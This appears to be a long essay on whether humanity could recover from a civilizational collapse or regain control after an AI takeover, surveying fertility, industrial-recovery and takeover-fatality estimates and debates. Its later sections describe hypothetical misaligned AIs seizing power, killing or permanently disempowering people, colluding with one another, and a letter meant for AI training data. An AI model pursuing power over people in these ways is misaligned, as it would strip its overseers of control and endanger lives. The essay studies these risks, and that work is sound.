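Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of the economy separately from the shares of labour and capital, the proportion of major corporate decisions AI makes, and how much money it spends without human supervision. They would also measure how much popular culture AI produces and how complex legislation has become. All of these measures could rise while people remained firmly in control.

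A failed attempt to reverse a decision would be better evidence. Suppose voters elect a government that has promised to take welfare decisions back from an AI system. It has the majority and legal authority to do so, but four years later the system still makes the decisions, because no one else can do the work or switching would cost too much. One such failure might only mean that the promise was foolish. Repeated failures across several countries and industries, on matters where governments used to get their way, would be strong evidence that people were losing influence. Regular successes would be evidence against it, however much work AI was doing.

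Researchers could look for earlier signs without waiting for an election. They could measure how long a ministry or hospital can operate with its AI systems switched off, and how many people are qualified to take over the systems' work. They could also check whether governments spent less on schools after coming to rely on AI revenue. These tests would reveal little about a rich world whose people have no influence, where everyone is comfortable and nobody has tried to change anything for decades.

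## Whether survivors of a collapse would rebuild

In a collapse, industry, government and trade disappear across most of the world, but some people survive. AI could help cause one if someone used it to design a pathogen, if it escalated a war, or if it failed after people had come to rely on it for food and electricity. Survivors would feel a daily need to rebuild, unlike people who live in a rich world but have no influence.

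To recover fully, the survivors and their descendants would have to stay alive, regrow the population, regain farming and industry, and then develop dangerous technology again without another disaster. The chance of completing all four steps is the product of the chances of each step, given that the earlier ones succeeded. If each chance were 90%, the total would be about 66%, so even someone optimistic about every step could expect the whole effort to fail about one time in three.

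### Staying alive

The researcher Luisa Rodriguez imagined three catastrophes and asked whether each would lead to human extinction within about a generation.

| Share of people killed | Survivors | Other damage | Her view of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None to infrastructure or climate | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Wrecked infrastructure and a nuclear winter | Very unlikely |
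| 99.99% | 800,000 | Similar damage, after a war with nuclear and biological weapons | Fairly unlikely |

Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not once somewhere between 99.999% and 99.9999% of people have died, which would leave 80,000 to 8,000 survivors. She relied on published research, interviews with experts and rough calculations, and she says she spent only an hour or two on some of the questions.

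Her case for survival starts with the food left in shops, warehouses and grain stores. It would feed billions of people for only several months to a year, so in the milder cases she expects violent competition and mass starvation. But it would last a smaller population longer, perhaps a decade or more. During this "grace period", townspeople could learn to farm, fish and hunt. Between one and two billion people already live by small-scale farming, and she expects more than 50 million of them to have the skills and resources to feed themselves even if every modern system failed. A nuclear winter would make this much harder, but she thinks farming would remain possible in places such as Australia and New Zealand, because the Southern Hemisphere would cool less than the Northern. She expects the cold to last ten years at most.

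Learning to live off the land can be harder than it sounds. More than 100 fit, well-supplied men died on the Franklin expedition to the Arctic because they did not know the hunting techniques that let the local Inuit thrive. Rodriguez replies that survivors would have books, knives, matches and tarpaulins, and she found that a popular survival handbook covers almost all the techniques the explorers needed. But using a technique while hungry is much harder than reading about it, and she is unsure whether she has underestimated the difficulty.

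Humanity would survive if even one large enough group did, and she puts the minimum at between 100 and 1,000 people. If there are n groups and each has an independent chance q of dying out, then

P(extinction) = qⁿ.

Suppose 800,000 survivors live in 800 groups of 1,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. The chance that all the groups die out is about 1 in 3,000. If the survivors live in 80 groups of 10,000 instead, and each group still has a 99% chance of dying out, it rises to 45%. But a larger group should be harder to wipe out, and Rodriguez thinks 90% is the most anyone should assume for a group of 10,000. That lowers the chance of extinction to about 1 in 5,000.

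These low figures depend on the groups' fates being independent. If there is a 5% chance that something kills every group, such as a climate in which nobody can grow food, the chance of extinction is at least 5%, however many groups there are. Rodriguez acknowledges this but expects survivors to be scattered and travel to be slow, so a drought or epidemic that destroyed one group would usually spare others far away. Her argument is weaker for hostile AI systems that remained active after the collapse, because they could look for survivors everywhere.

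### Regrowing the population

A few hundred thousand farmers could not run a steel industry, so the population would have to grow first. If 800,000 people increased by 1% a year, they would number 8 billion after about 925 years. At 0.1% a year, this would take about 9,200 years. In a separate draft on whether survivors would regain modern technology, Rodriguez expects the population to rebound quickly. She thinks people would keep or relearn farming, hygiene and simple medicine, such as giving sugar, salt and clean water to people with diarrhoea, and she sees no other major limit on population growth.

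This assumes that people will have more than enough children to replace themselves whenever food and health allow it. Geruso and Spears (2023), in *With a Whimper*, give reasons to doubt that. They found 27 countries with reliable records where women born since 1950 had come to average fewer than 1.9 children over a lifetime. The average has not risen back above 2 in any of them, although some governments have tried to encourage parenthood. A stable population needs slightly more than 2 children per woman. If the whole world settled at the United States' 2020 rate of 1.66, each generation would be about a fifth smaller than the one before, and annual births would fall from about 140 million in 2022 to 10 million by 2445.

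A religious group that favoured large families could in theory grow to make up most of the population. Geruso and Spears argue that this would require its birth rate to stay high and its children to stay in the group. In practice, birth rates in such groups have been falling too, and children often leave.

All this evidence comes from societies with functioning governments, and much of it from rich countries with schools, contraception and city jobs. Survivors who farmed by hand would have more use for children's labour and less access to contraception, so they might have much larger families, although more of their children would die. The evidence is more relevant to a later stage, when the survivors' descendants are healthier and better educated. Birth rates could then fall below replacement while the population was still too small to make, say, computer chips. The published version of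 the chapter, *Depopulation and Longtermism* (2025), adds that even temporary low fertility can do lasting harm. A few centuries of it could leave only a few hundred million people, and a disaster that a larger population could have withstood might then ruin their prospects.

Even a growing population might never make up for the people it lost. If half the world's people died and the rest kept growing at the earlier rate of 1% a year, the population would return to its old size after 70 years, but it would still be half what it would have been without the disaster. *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (Alexandrie and Eden, 2025) defines recovery as reaching the size the population would have had without the disaster, and examines what three economic models of fertility imply about it.

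In one model, custom determines how many children people have, regardless of wages and wealth, so a population reduced by a disaster never catches up to where it would have been. The Malthusian model assumes a fixed supply of land or other natural resources. A disaster leaves more for each survivor, so people have larger families until the population returns to its old ceiling. In the Barro–Becker model, parents care about both their own consumption and having children. A disaster that kills people but spares machines and buildings raises wages, which makes children easier to afford but also means parents lose more income when they take time away from work. When Alexandrie and Eden put numbers into this model, the population partly catches up after losses below about 13% and falls further behind after larger ones. They offer this only as evidence that the effects of a shock could grow over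 time.

If a war destroys people, buildings and natural resources in equal proportion, none of the three models produces a rebound. The survivors earn the same wages and have the same resources per person as before, so they have no new reason to have more children. Alexandrie concludes that nothing guarantees recovery after a catastrophe short of extinction. This weakens a common argument for giving priority to preventing extinction. Extinction eliminates 100% of the people alive now and 100% of every later generation. A disaster that kills 10% and leaves every later generation 10% smaller has the same ratio of future to present losses. If governments already spend money where it saves the most lives now, preventing the smaller disaster could do as much long-term good per pound as preventing extinction.

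The Malthusian model probably fits the first centuries after a severe collapse best. Most economists think it no longer applies because industry freed people from the limits of the land, but a collapse would bring those limits back. Wars and epidemics also tend to leave survivors with more farmland per person. Rodriguez's optimism is therefore reasonable for a population of subsistence farmers. It is less clear that their descendants would eventually number in the billions.

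### Regaining farming and industry

Farming began independently in several parts of the world within a few thousand years, after the last ice age gave way to a warmer, more stable climate. Rodriguez infers that survivors who had lost farming would soon take it up again if the climate allowed.

History also gives a rough idea of how long it takes to build an industrial society from scratch. Zeder's 2011 review of early agriculture in the Near East estimated that farming took about 2,000 years to become established after the first attempts. Wand and Hoyer (2024) studied 23 regions and found that simple farming societies typically took about 2,500 years to become complex pre-industrial ones. In today's richest countries, the share of workers in farming began to fall around 1500, which suggests that the final stage took about 500 years. The three stages total about 5,000 years, with a range of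 about 3,400 to 8,500 given the uncertainty in each.

These figures come from societies that completed each stage, so they measure how long success takes but not how likely it is. Modern humans existed for perhaps 200,000 years before any of them farmed. Experience of recovering from declines may also matter, and modern civilisation has almost none. Riris and colleagues (2024) used radiocarbon dates to follow populations over 30,000 years and found that those with more frequent past declines recovered faster.

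People rebuilding after a collapse could draw on books, ruins and the memories of older survivors. In *Update on civilizational collapse research*, Ladish (2020) expected full recovery within a few decades to a couple of hundred years, even after the loss of key technologies and a large part of the population. He thought recovery would depend mainly on governments, because individuals lack the resources and infrastructure to rebuild on their own.

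Ladish's estimate and the 5,000-year total differ mostly because they have different starting points. A country that still had a government, some power stations and the engineers who ran them could have those engineers train replacements. If nobody managed this within a lifetime, everyone who had operated the old systems would be dead, which Rodriguez thinks would make recovery much harder.

Her own estimates cover both possibilities, but she attached strong caveats to them. She wrote the draft in 2019 and 2020, and when she published it more than two years later, she called the research outdated in the title. In her opening note, she describes the draft as incomplete and probably wrong in places, and says she now thinks stagnation is somewhat more likely than she did when she wrote it. The method is still useful because it shows which assumptions produce the optimism.

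Industry first appeared roughly 10,000 years after farming, so she assumes it would take about that long on average if history ran again. If Britain was very lucky to industrialise when it did, the average might be 90,000 years. She then guesses how much each of several factors would speed up or slow down a second industrialisation.

| Factor | Effect on speed |
|---|---|
| Natural resources and leftover equipment | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
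| Knowledge in books and objects | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Faster population growth | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Surviving institutions, norms and values | 5 to 10 times |
| Possible hostility to technology | 0.9 to 1 times |

Multiplied together, these factors make recovery about 3 to 90 times faster, so it would take 100 to 3,700 years, or 1,000 to 33,000 if Britain was lucky. Institutions and values make the largest difference by far, and she calls her view of them very speculative. Without them, the combined multiplier on speed is about 0.5 to 9, so industry could take almost twice as long to return as it took to arrive the first time.

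She also gives a 97% to 99.99% chance that people would regain industry before a natural disaster wiped them out. This assumes that industry always returns if people survive long enough, which is uncertain because there has been only one industrial revolution. *Civilization Re-Emerging After a Catastrophic Collapse* (MichaelA, 2020) describes a talk in which the philosopher Karim Jebari suggested, pessimistically, that industry was something of a "lucky shot". Many societies invented farming separately, but only one industrialised, even though China and Bengal seem to have had most of the usual ingredients.

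MichaelA replies that industrial methods may have spread too quickly for anyone else to invent them independently. Song-dynasty China had blast furnaces and water-powered textile machinery long before Britain did, but its growth stalled in the thirteenth century. This is compatible with either view, since China could have lacked some rare ingredient or the dynasty could merely have fallen at a bad time. In the discussion of the talk, David Manheim makes what may be a stronger point. He thinks early societies mainly lacked the knowledge that a particular kind of progress was possible. Survivors living among the remains of aircraft and power stations would have that knowledge.

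### Fuel, climate and lost skills

Survivors who knew how to make steel would still need fuel to make it. Britain industrialised with coal that was easy to reach, and people have since burned much of that kind of coal. Rodriguez points to the North Antelope Rochelle mine in Wyoming, where the coal is close enough to the surface to dig without particularly advanced technology. In 2018 the mine produced about 100 million tons, twice Britain's output in 1850. She also suggests charcoal, which burns hotter than coal and is renewable.

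Both suggestions have limits. A mine in Wyoming would be little use to survivors in New Zealand, and continued mining leaves less coal in it every year. Charcoal requires large forests, which would compete with farms for land. Lewis Dartnell, whose book *The Knowledge* supplies much of Rodriguez's account of rebuilding, has written that an industrial revolution without coal would be very difficult at best.

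Metals might be easier to find than they were the first time, because ruined cities would be full of refined metal. Old equipment could also save a lot of work. The first precise metal screw threads took 200 to 300 years of gradual improvement, but survivors who found one good screw in an abandoned workshop could use it to make many more.

Climate change is the main reason Rodriguez became more pessimistic. Extreme warming could make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers, and temperatures would take hundreds of thousands of years to return to present levels. In that case, survivors who knew how to farm might still be unable to grow enough food to free people for other work.

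People can also lose a skill while its products survive. The Pantheon and the Colosseum remained standing, yet builders mostly lost the ability to make concrete structures and didn't regain it until 1824. The inhabitants of one island in Vanuatu forgot how to build seaworthy canoes and could no longer leave. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich explains such losses partly by population size. Most pupils end up slightly worse than their teacher. In a large population a few turn out better, and others can learn from them, but in a small one there may be none, so the skill declines with each generation. Surviving books and seed banks would help people rebuild, but much of what a surgeon or machinist knows has never been written down.

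### Collapsing more than once

A society that regained modern technology would also regain the means to destroy itself. *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe* argues against treating a single recovery as final. It divides the future into stages such as pre-industrial life, industry, a "time of perils" in which people can wreck their own civilisation, and settlement of other planets. Its model is a Markov chain, which gives a probability of moving from each stage to every other, including back to an earlier one. Success is defined as having self-sustaining settlements around more than one star, because the model assumes that such a civilisation would be safe.

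The essay does not put numbers on most of these probabilities, but invented ones show how the idea works. Suppose every attempt to get through the time of perils has a 0.6 chance of success, a 0.3 chance of collapse and a 0.1 chance of extinction, and that survivors rebuild after 0.8 of collapses. Let V be the chance of eventual success at the start of an attempt. Then

V = 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.8 × V, so V = 0.6 / 0.76 ≈ 0.79.

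Just after a collapse, before anyone knows whether the survivors will rebuild, the chance is 0.8 × 0.79, or about 0.63. A collapse therefore lowers the chance by about 0.16, a fifth as much as extinction would, because survivors never rebuild after a fifth of collapses and, in this version, a society that rebuilds has the same chance as the one before.

In another version, the chance of success can fall after each collapse. If the survivors have enough easily reached fuel and minerals for only one more attempt, with a 0.4 chance of success, and nobody rebuilds if it fails, the chance of eventual success is about 0.70 at the start and 0.32 just after the first collapse. A collapse is then more than half as bad as extinction. The essay suggests that coal might be useful only to the first society that rebuilds, and that phosphorus for fertiliser might run out two or three collapses from now.

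Survivors might instead learn from the disaster. But even if every second attempt succeeded, the chance of success just after a collapse would be 0.80, because a fifth of collapses would still be final. The chance at the start would be 0.84, so with these numbers a collapse would lower the chance of success however much survivors learned from it.

These differences affect what people should do before a collapse. If resources limit how many times societies can try to rebuild, saving some for later societies may do more good than helping the next one rebuild quickly. A nuclear war that burned cities and their contents would also be worse than a pandemic that killed as many people but left everything else intact. A slow recovery would be hard on the people living through it but could have some advantages. After 10,000 years, unlike after 500, forests would have regrown and much of the excess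 carbon dioxide would have left the air.

The model mostly leaves out how a civilisation reached its current stage. A society that lost its industry last year and one about to industrialise after a thousand years of farming could both count as pre-industrial, although their knowledge and politics would be very different.

### Whether a rebuilt society would be better or worse

The model also leaves out values, so a cruel civilisation that reached the stars would count as a success. Jebari's talk considered how closely a rebuilt civilisation would resemble one that had never collapsed. Commenting on the talk, MichaelA expects the technology to be similar but is much less confident that political systems and moral views would be. He doubts, for example, that liberal democracy and concern for people in other countries would reliably return.

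Manheim is more hopeful and expects societies to keep arriving at markets and governments that respond to their citizens, because nobody has found a clearly better alternative after centuries of thought. MichaelA answers that the best system for one country may depend on what its neighbours are like. If most countries emerged from the disaster with Soviet-style governments and working factories, the few democracies might have nobody to trade with, and the other countries might unite against them. Neither claims much confidence, and no historical case comes close to settling the question.

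How people survived a collapse could shape any society they rebuilt. Rodriguez expects armed groups to seize food in the early months, and a reader of her stagnation draft worried that the people most inclined to read books and rebuild would be the ones who died. Sociologists have found that people mostly cooperate after disasters, but earthquake victims can usually expect outside help, which survivors of a collapse might not get. A collapse could also bring down a tyranny that would otherwise have lasted, so there is no simple reason to expect a rebuilt society to have worse values. Ladish is similarly unsure how much danger a recovered civilisation would face. He suggests that trying to improve its prospects in advance may be as worthwhile as trying to protect the present one.

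### Systems that fail together

Rodriguez's estimates apply to the world as it was when she wrote. A society that depended on AI might collapse differently and leave its survivors with different skills.

She notes that efficient systems are often fragile. Hospitals that share supplies can each keep less in reserve, which works well until all of them run short at once. In an experiment she cites, participants managed an imaginary power company that served ten cities and chose how much spare capacity to keep. Those who could move surplus power between cities were 35 times more likely to suffer a failure in all ten.

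AI could connect systems that now fail separately. If electricity networks, ports, water companies and farm machinery all came to depend on a few AI models in a few data centres, one faulty update or cyberattack could stop them all on the same day. Restarting them might be difficult, because the data centres would need electricity and the electricity network would need the AI. Manual controls and trained staff would solve this, but they cost money every year and seem unnecessary until something goes wrong. The danger is an inference from other kinds of network. It would be much smaller if organisations used a variety of AI systems that could run on their own premises.

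Dependence on AI could also leave survivors less able to cope. Rodriguez's case for survival relies heavily on small farmers who know how to feed themselves without modern systems. If AI and robots made food so cheap that most of these farmers gave up the land, which might be very good for them, far fewer people would know how to grow crops by hand. Geruso and Spears allow that machines might one day do the work that now requires a large population. If a society came to rely on such machines and let its population shrink, a collapse would leave it without the machines and with few people to do the work.

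A failure of this kind would not necessarily make extinction much more likely. Once the networks had stopped, groups of survivors would no longer depend on them, and what happened to one group would have less effect on the others. The failure would probably do more damage to the later steps of rebuilding, because regaining industry takes people who know how it works. AI might also help with those steps, since a model running on a laptop with a solar panel could explain how to repair a pump or treat an infection. But the model would be available only as long as the laptop worked, and advanced chips would be among the last things a rebuilding society learned to make.

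### Meeting AI again

Descendants who regained computing could eventually build advanced AI again. Knowing that something is possible speeds up recovery, as Manheim points out, but it would also speed up the return of whatever caused the collapse. People who found old research papers or stored models might develop powerful AI while their governments were still too weak to regulate it. They might also be more careful than their ancestors if someone had worked out what went wrong and left a record. *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe* says it is conceivable that caution would give the first rebuilt societies a better chance than the present one has.

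Survivors might refuse to build AI. Rodriguez doubts that people would reject technology in general for long, because every group would have to agree and keep agreeing for centuries. She adds that people often find a way around narrower bans. After countries agreed to prohibit lasers that blind people permanently, for example, some developed lasers that blind them temporarily. People would give up less under a ban on AI than under a ban on industry, since they could still have electricity, antibiotics and railways. But the ban would still have to hold against any group that saw an advantage in breaking it.

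A ban that only postponed the danger would not improve the chance of eventual success. In the first version of the illustration, that chance is 0.63 just after a collapse, and it stays at 0.63 if people wait a thousand years and then take the same risks. It would rise to 0.73 if they used that time to halve the chances of collapse and extinction in every later attempt.

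## What could be regained after an AI takeover

Survivors of a collapse have to cope with hunger, disease and missing knowledge, but nobody is trying to stop them from rebuilding. After an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control of society against people's wishes, those systems are still there. If people built a blast furnace, the systems could notice it, work out what it was for and decide whether to allow it.

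Having more time also helps the survivors of a collapse more than it helps people under AI rule. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the survivors have a 1% chance of regaining industry in every century. Their chance of regaining it within 10,000 years is then 63%. Now suppose that people under AI rule have a 10% chance of regaining control in the first decade, and that this chance halves every decade as the AI systems become more secure. Their total chance never exceeds 19%.

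### What people could lose

What people would have to regain depends on what they had lost. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Adam Bales (2024) distinguishes three losses that "disempowerment" can cover. Domination means someone holds illegitimate power over other people and can make them do things they would not otherwise do. A basketball coach has power over her players, but she does not dominate them if they have agreed to it and she uses it for their good. Incapacitation is the loss of the ability to build a good life, with food, shelter, friends and something worthwhile to do. Disenfranchisement is the loss of humanity's influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

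People can suffer or recover from one of these losses without the others. People who live in a rich world but have no influence are disenfranchised but not incapacitated. Within a few decades of a takeover, people might be living comfortably again but still have no say in anything larger than their own town.

### From powerful AIs to powerless people

Bales argues that even if AI systems held enormous power, it would not follow that people held very little. When one party dominates another, the other necessarily loses power. But the usual argument that AIs will seek power is about the power to get things done. Money, energy and technology help with almost any goal, so AI systems with very different goals would all have reason to acquire them. One party can gain this kind of power without anyone else losing it. For example, a researcher who cures cancer grows rich, and her patients can also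 do more than before. To conclude that powerful AIs would leave people powerless, one needs a further reason to think that people would lose power as the AIs gained it.

AIs might want to control people to use their labour, or to stop them from switching the AIs off or building a rival. But weak systems could not control anyone, and extremely strong ones could do the work better themselves and would have little to fear from people. Only systems in between, in what Bales calls the Goldilocks zone, would have both the ability to dominate people and a reason to do so, and perhaps no system will ever be in that zone. Hiring people might also be cheaper and safer than conquering them, because they would fight back with whatever AI systems they still controlled.

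However strong they were, AIs could also ruin people's lives without controlling anyone, by taking the land, energy and materials that people need. Bales thinks the danger depends mainly on the scope of their goals. A system that aims to give good advice about one share purchase in the next minute needs few resources, while one that aims to make as much money as possible, with no limit on time or method, can always use more. Many systems with modest goals might together have the same effect, even if each used little.

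Bales concludes that the case for radical disempowerment is fairly strong if AIs are far more capable than people and have goals that no amount of resources would satisfy. He considers the evidence for those assumptions speculative and is sceptical that a takeover will happen.

Bales also suggests that AIs that dominated people only out of fear or a need for their work might lose interest as they grew stronger. The AIs might then leave people alone, particularly if their own goals were modest. People would regain much of their daily freedom without having done anything to win it, but they would keep it only while the AIs had no use for anything people owned.

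### How many people would survive

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has tried to estimate how many people would live to see any of this. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he assumes that misaligned AIs, meaning AIs that act flagrantly against their developers' intentions, seize effectively all power. He guesses that there is then about a 25% chance that everyone dies as a result within 300 years. If humanity survives, he expects about 35% of the people now alive to die on average. Together these give

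0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51,

so about half of the people now alive would die in expectation. Greenblatt counts it as death if an AI changes someone so drastically, without consent, that it is effectively a different person.

| Cause | Chance that a large share of people die | Chance that everyone dies |
|---|---|---|
| The AIs' industrial expansion | 25% | 15% |
| The takeover itself, including failed attempts | No separate figure; kills about 25% of people on average | 5% |
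| AIs that want people dead or drastically altered | 8% | 4% |

The figures for the takeover itself apply only if industrial expansion does not kill everyone. Expansion is the largest risk because AIs that built factories and power stations as fast as possible might boil the oceans or dismantle the Earth for materials. During the takeover, weaker AIs would have more reason to kill than stronger ones, because they would find it harder to win while billions of people could still resist.

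Greenblatt describes *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. In the discussion below it, he later raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion would kill more than half of all people to about 35%. Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, thinks an intermediate death toll is unlikely and expects either relatively few deaths or extinction. This matters a lot for recovery, because an expected death toll of 50% could mean that four billion people survive to attempt a recovery, or that there is an even chance that all eight billion survive or nobody does.

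### Whether AIs would spare people

Greenblatt thinks people might survive an AI takeover, largely because keeping them alive would take so few of the AIs' resources. He estimates that it would probably delay the AIs' expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. That delay would reduce the resources they could eventually reach by well under a billionth. Scanning people's brains and running them as computer programs might use only about a trillionth.

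Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of the view that advanced AI would kill everyone, argues that an AI would not spare humanity just because doing so would take few of its resources. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), he imagines an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. Leaving a gap for the Earth would mean giving up about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light. The same share of Bernard Arnault's fortune, then about $170 billion, is $77. Arnault does not give $77 to anyone who asks, though he would spend it on something he wanted. Similarly, the solar system's vast resources would not protect people unless the AI wanted them to survive.

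Yudkowsky also rejects the idea that people could pay for their sunlight through trade. Two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In his example, each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, the more productive country needs 26 hours of work and the other needs 50. If each makes more of what it is relatively good at and they trade the surplus, they need 25 and 45. But this only compares trading with leaving each other alone, so it does not show that the stronger country gains more by trading than by taking the other's land. Nor does it show that the weaker side could earn enough to live on. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but their work was no longer always worth the price of their hay.

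What could be regained then depends on whether AIs would care about people at least slightly. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly 'nice'"?* (2024) traces this dispute to essays by Nate Soares and replies by Paul Christiano, both AI safety researchers. Soares argues that an AI with no concern for people would kill them for several independent reasons. It could burn living things for energy, it could take the sunlight, and people left alive might build another superintelligence.

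Christiano thinks a takeover would have about an even chance of killing billions of people, but he considers it a strong assumption that an AI would be totally indifferent to human survival. Sparing people would take so little that even a faint preference for their survival could be enough. Humanity spends far more than a trillionth of its income, or about $100 a year, on preserving nature and on many other causes that bring no profit. He sees many ways an AI might come to have a faint preference about the civilisation that made it.

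Soares replies that an AI's faint concern for people could take many forms, most of which would not help them. An AI might ruin people by granting their wishes too literally, or remake them into something it liked better. He thinks getting an AI to care in the right way, even slightly, is almost as hard as solving alignment as a whole. Christiano answers that people trying to help a weaker species would usually stop if it objected, and would not need a perfect theory of its interests to avoid killing it.

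Another objection, from the discussion below *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, is that an AI could care slightly about something without being willing to give up even a little for it. A shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents spends her whole fruit budget on peaches, rather than 1% of it on apples. Likewise, if an AI had to give up one galaxy to save the Earth, and valued the Earth at less than a galaxy, it would give up the Earth, even if it had billions of other galaxies. Greenblatt replies that he means a different kind of caring, which makes an agent willing to give up a tiny share of whatever it has. He thinks that people often care in this way, and that few of them would kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy.

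An AI with this kind of concern might still fail to act on it. It might be so impatient that a month's delay seemed a serious loss, or be racing other AIs that would overtake it if it slowed down. It might also never get round to something it cared so little about. Greenblatt originally estimated a roughly 70% chance that AIs would have some small motive to spare people and that the motive would be enough. He later estimated a roughly 35% chance that AIs would care enough for their own reasons. A commenter on Redwood Research's copy of the essay gave at most 10–15% for all the motives combined. These estimates are all guesses about the psychology of AIs that nobody has built.

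An AI's motive to keep people alive could also come from bargains with other agents. An AI spreading through space might meet aliens who would reward it for having kept people alive. It might also suspect that it was running in a computer simulation designed to test how it treated them. Some writers also consider bargains between agents who can never communicate, which they call acausal trade. For example, a human civilisation elsewhere in reality might devote some of its resources to an AI's goals if it predicted that the AI would spare people here. Greenblatt estimates about a 75% chance that trade would give AIs enough incentive to keep people alive, if they care about acausal trade and nobody offers more for a different outcome.

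That second condition is easy to doubt. Soares points out that any rescuers would have countless other uses for their resources, and that relying on the charity of aliens is close to giving up. Even buyers who valued humanity might want something people would hate, such as a stored record, or a kind of zoo that ignored what the people in it wanted.

### Living on a small share

Vladimir Nesov argues in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* that if companies build AGI soon, a likely result is that people survive, live well and control almost nothing. He does not expect AIs to treat people as people treat farm animals. Animals on factory farms suffer as a side effect of farmers getting something valuable from them. AIs with mature technology would not need anything from people, so they would have no such reason to treat them badly. Once the AIs had invented good medicine and reliable protection,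 providing them would also take very few resources.

Nesov accepts that his argument fails if AIs care nothing for people, but he thinks that training on human writing might make them care enough. He suggests that people would probably not let a civilisation of intelligent octopuses die out if saving it took few resources and was completely safe. Readers responded by pointing to how people have actually treated indigenous peoples and other species. One mentioned that Jeff Bezos had paid to raise the engines of Apollo 11 from the seabed, which shows that billionaires sometimes preserve things they don't need. The same reader added, however, that the beneficiaries of such a whim do not choose what they receive.

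In Nesov's account, the loss is permanent because people would be left with too little matter. AIs can share an invention with people and still use it themselves, but they can't do that with a star. If AIs claimed nearly all the galaxies within reach, people would never have enough matter to build minds as powerful as the ones in charge. People couldn't make up for this with new inventions, because the AIs would already have discovered whatever there was to discover. In the extremely distant future, when energy ran short everywhere, people would run out first.

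Bales describes a scenario in which people keep the Earth and AIs settle the rest of the Milky Way. The AIs might leave the Earth alone out of slight concern for people, or because people still had weapons destructive enough to deter an attack. In Bales's terms, these people are not incapacitated but are largely disenfranchised, since nearly everything in civilisation happens elsewhere and without them. He leaves open whether this counts as disempowerment. How much has been lost depends on how well the AIs use the galaxy, and on whether value keeps rising with resources or levels off early.

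### Taking back control

People could do better than this only if the takeover were incomplete. Greenblatt's definition almost rules that out, because his AIs hold effectively all power. In an incomplete takeover, people would probably need three things at once. First, the AIs would have to be divided, so that no single system or alliance could crush every challenge. Second, people would need surviving institutions through which to agree on what they wanted and run a society. Third, at least one powerful AI would have to be willing to help them and then hand over control.

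Bales gives some support to the first and last of these. He suggests that if several AI systems competed for power, people might ally with some against others, and AI systems that people still controlled might narrow the gap in ability. But he offers this as a reason an AI might hesitate to attack. Undoing a successful takeover would be harder than deterring one, since people would have lost most of what made them useful as allies.

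The conditions also conflict with one another. Rival AIs are more likely to need human help than united ones, but they are also more dangerous to live among. Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason for humanity to die out after a takeover, because an AI at war would risk losing if it slowed down for people's sake. AIs might also find it easier to make agreements with one another than with people. Soares's point about a second superintelligence is especially relevant here, because any AI in power would have reason to prevent people from regaining the ability to build one.

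An AI willing to help people and strong enough to defeat the AIs in charge would also be strong enough to take their place. People would regain control only if it gave up its power or reliably did as they asked. To ensure that, they would have to solve the alignment problem under worse conditions than before the takeover. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, whom Bales cites, holds that people should want to avoid depending on a powerful AI's goodwill even if it never uses its power against them. By that standard, people rescued by a friendly AI would still have a master, though a good one.

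The best opportunity to recover anything might come early, before AIs have an overwhelming advantage. Nesov thinks this period could last longer than people usually expect, because the first AGIs might realise they could not guarantee the loyalty of anything much smarter than themselves, and might use their influence to delay superintelligence, perhaps for decades. People and AGIs could then come into conflict while neither had a decisive lead, although Nesov expects the AGIs to have the advantage. One of his readers finds the delay improbable and expects any real AGI to want faster progress. If that reader is right, people would have very little time to recover anything.

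### A letter to the successor

Some people have tried to influence the decision in advance. Chakrabarti (2025), a doctoral student at Goldsmiths in London, addresses *Epistle to the Successor* to a future AI that might be about to replace humanity. He hopes that AI companies will include it in their training data. It revises a 2023 letter by James Miller, Olle Häggström, Roman Yampolskiy and Alexander Miller. Earlier attempts include a 2021 message by Alexey Turchin, which was meant to persuade even an AI whose overriding goal is to make paperclips to keep people alive.

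In his letter, Chakrabarti uses "replace" to mean killing or enslaving people, greatly increasing their suffering, or ruining the conditions in which they can live. He expressly excludes taking control of the rest of the universe, as long as the AI does so without much risk of these harms. He is therefore asking for the outcome that Nesov predicts, in which people survive with a small share of the universe and no power over the rest.

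Most of its arguments appeal to the AI's own interests. An AI that keeps people alive can still change its mind when it knows more. If it destroyed them and later wanted them back, reviving them might take more resources than preserving them would have, and the revived people would have less reason to trust it. Aliens might judge the AI's character by how it had treated its makers. The AI might also have to fear its own creations, because it could not closely supervise the agents it sent to distant stars. It would be safer if those agents followed a norm of sparing their creators.

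If none of this persuades the AI, Chakrabarti asks it at least to make sure that it has the technical ability to restore the Earth to its previous state. This is a much weaker safeguard than survival, because someone would have to decide to use the stored record, and after extinction that decision would belong to the AI or to whoever came after it. One participant in the discussion of *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* imagines an AI restarting humanity from genetic data and internet archives, but notes that even then, everyone alive at the time would still have died.

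The fallback also exposes a weakness in the main argument. If the AI's reason for keeping people is that they might prove useful one day, a record may serve almost as well as a living population and take up far less room. And for every alien the AI can imagine rewarding it for mercy, it can imagine another rewarding it for something else. Chakrabarti admits that the AI would already know his arguments and could probably refute them, and he calls the project "quixotic". But writing the letter takes very little effort, and he also hopes it will lead others to find better arguments.

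### Whether AIs could be worthy heirs

Towards the end of the letter, Chakrabarti concedes that humanity may not deserve to stay in charge forever. He asks only for a postponement, perhaps of hundreds of years. His concession raises doubt about whether an AI civilisation should count as a loss at all.

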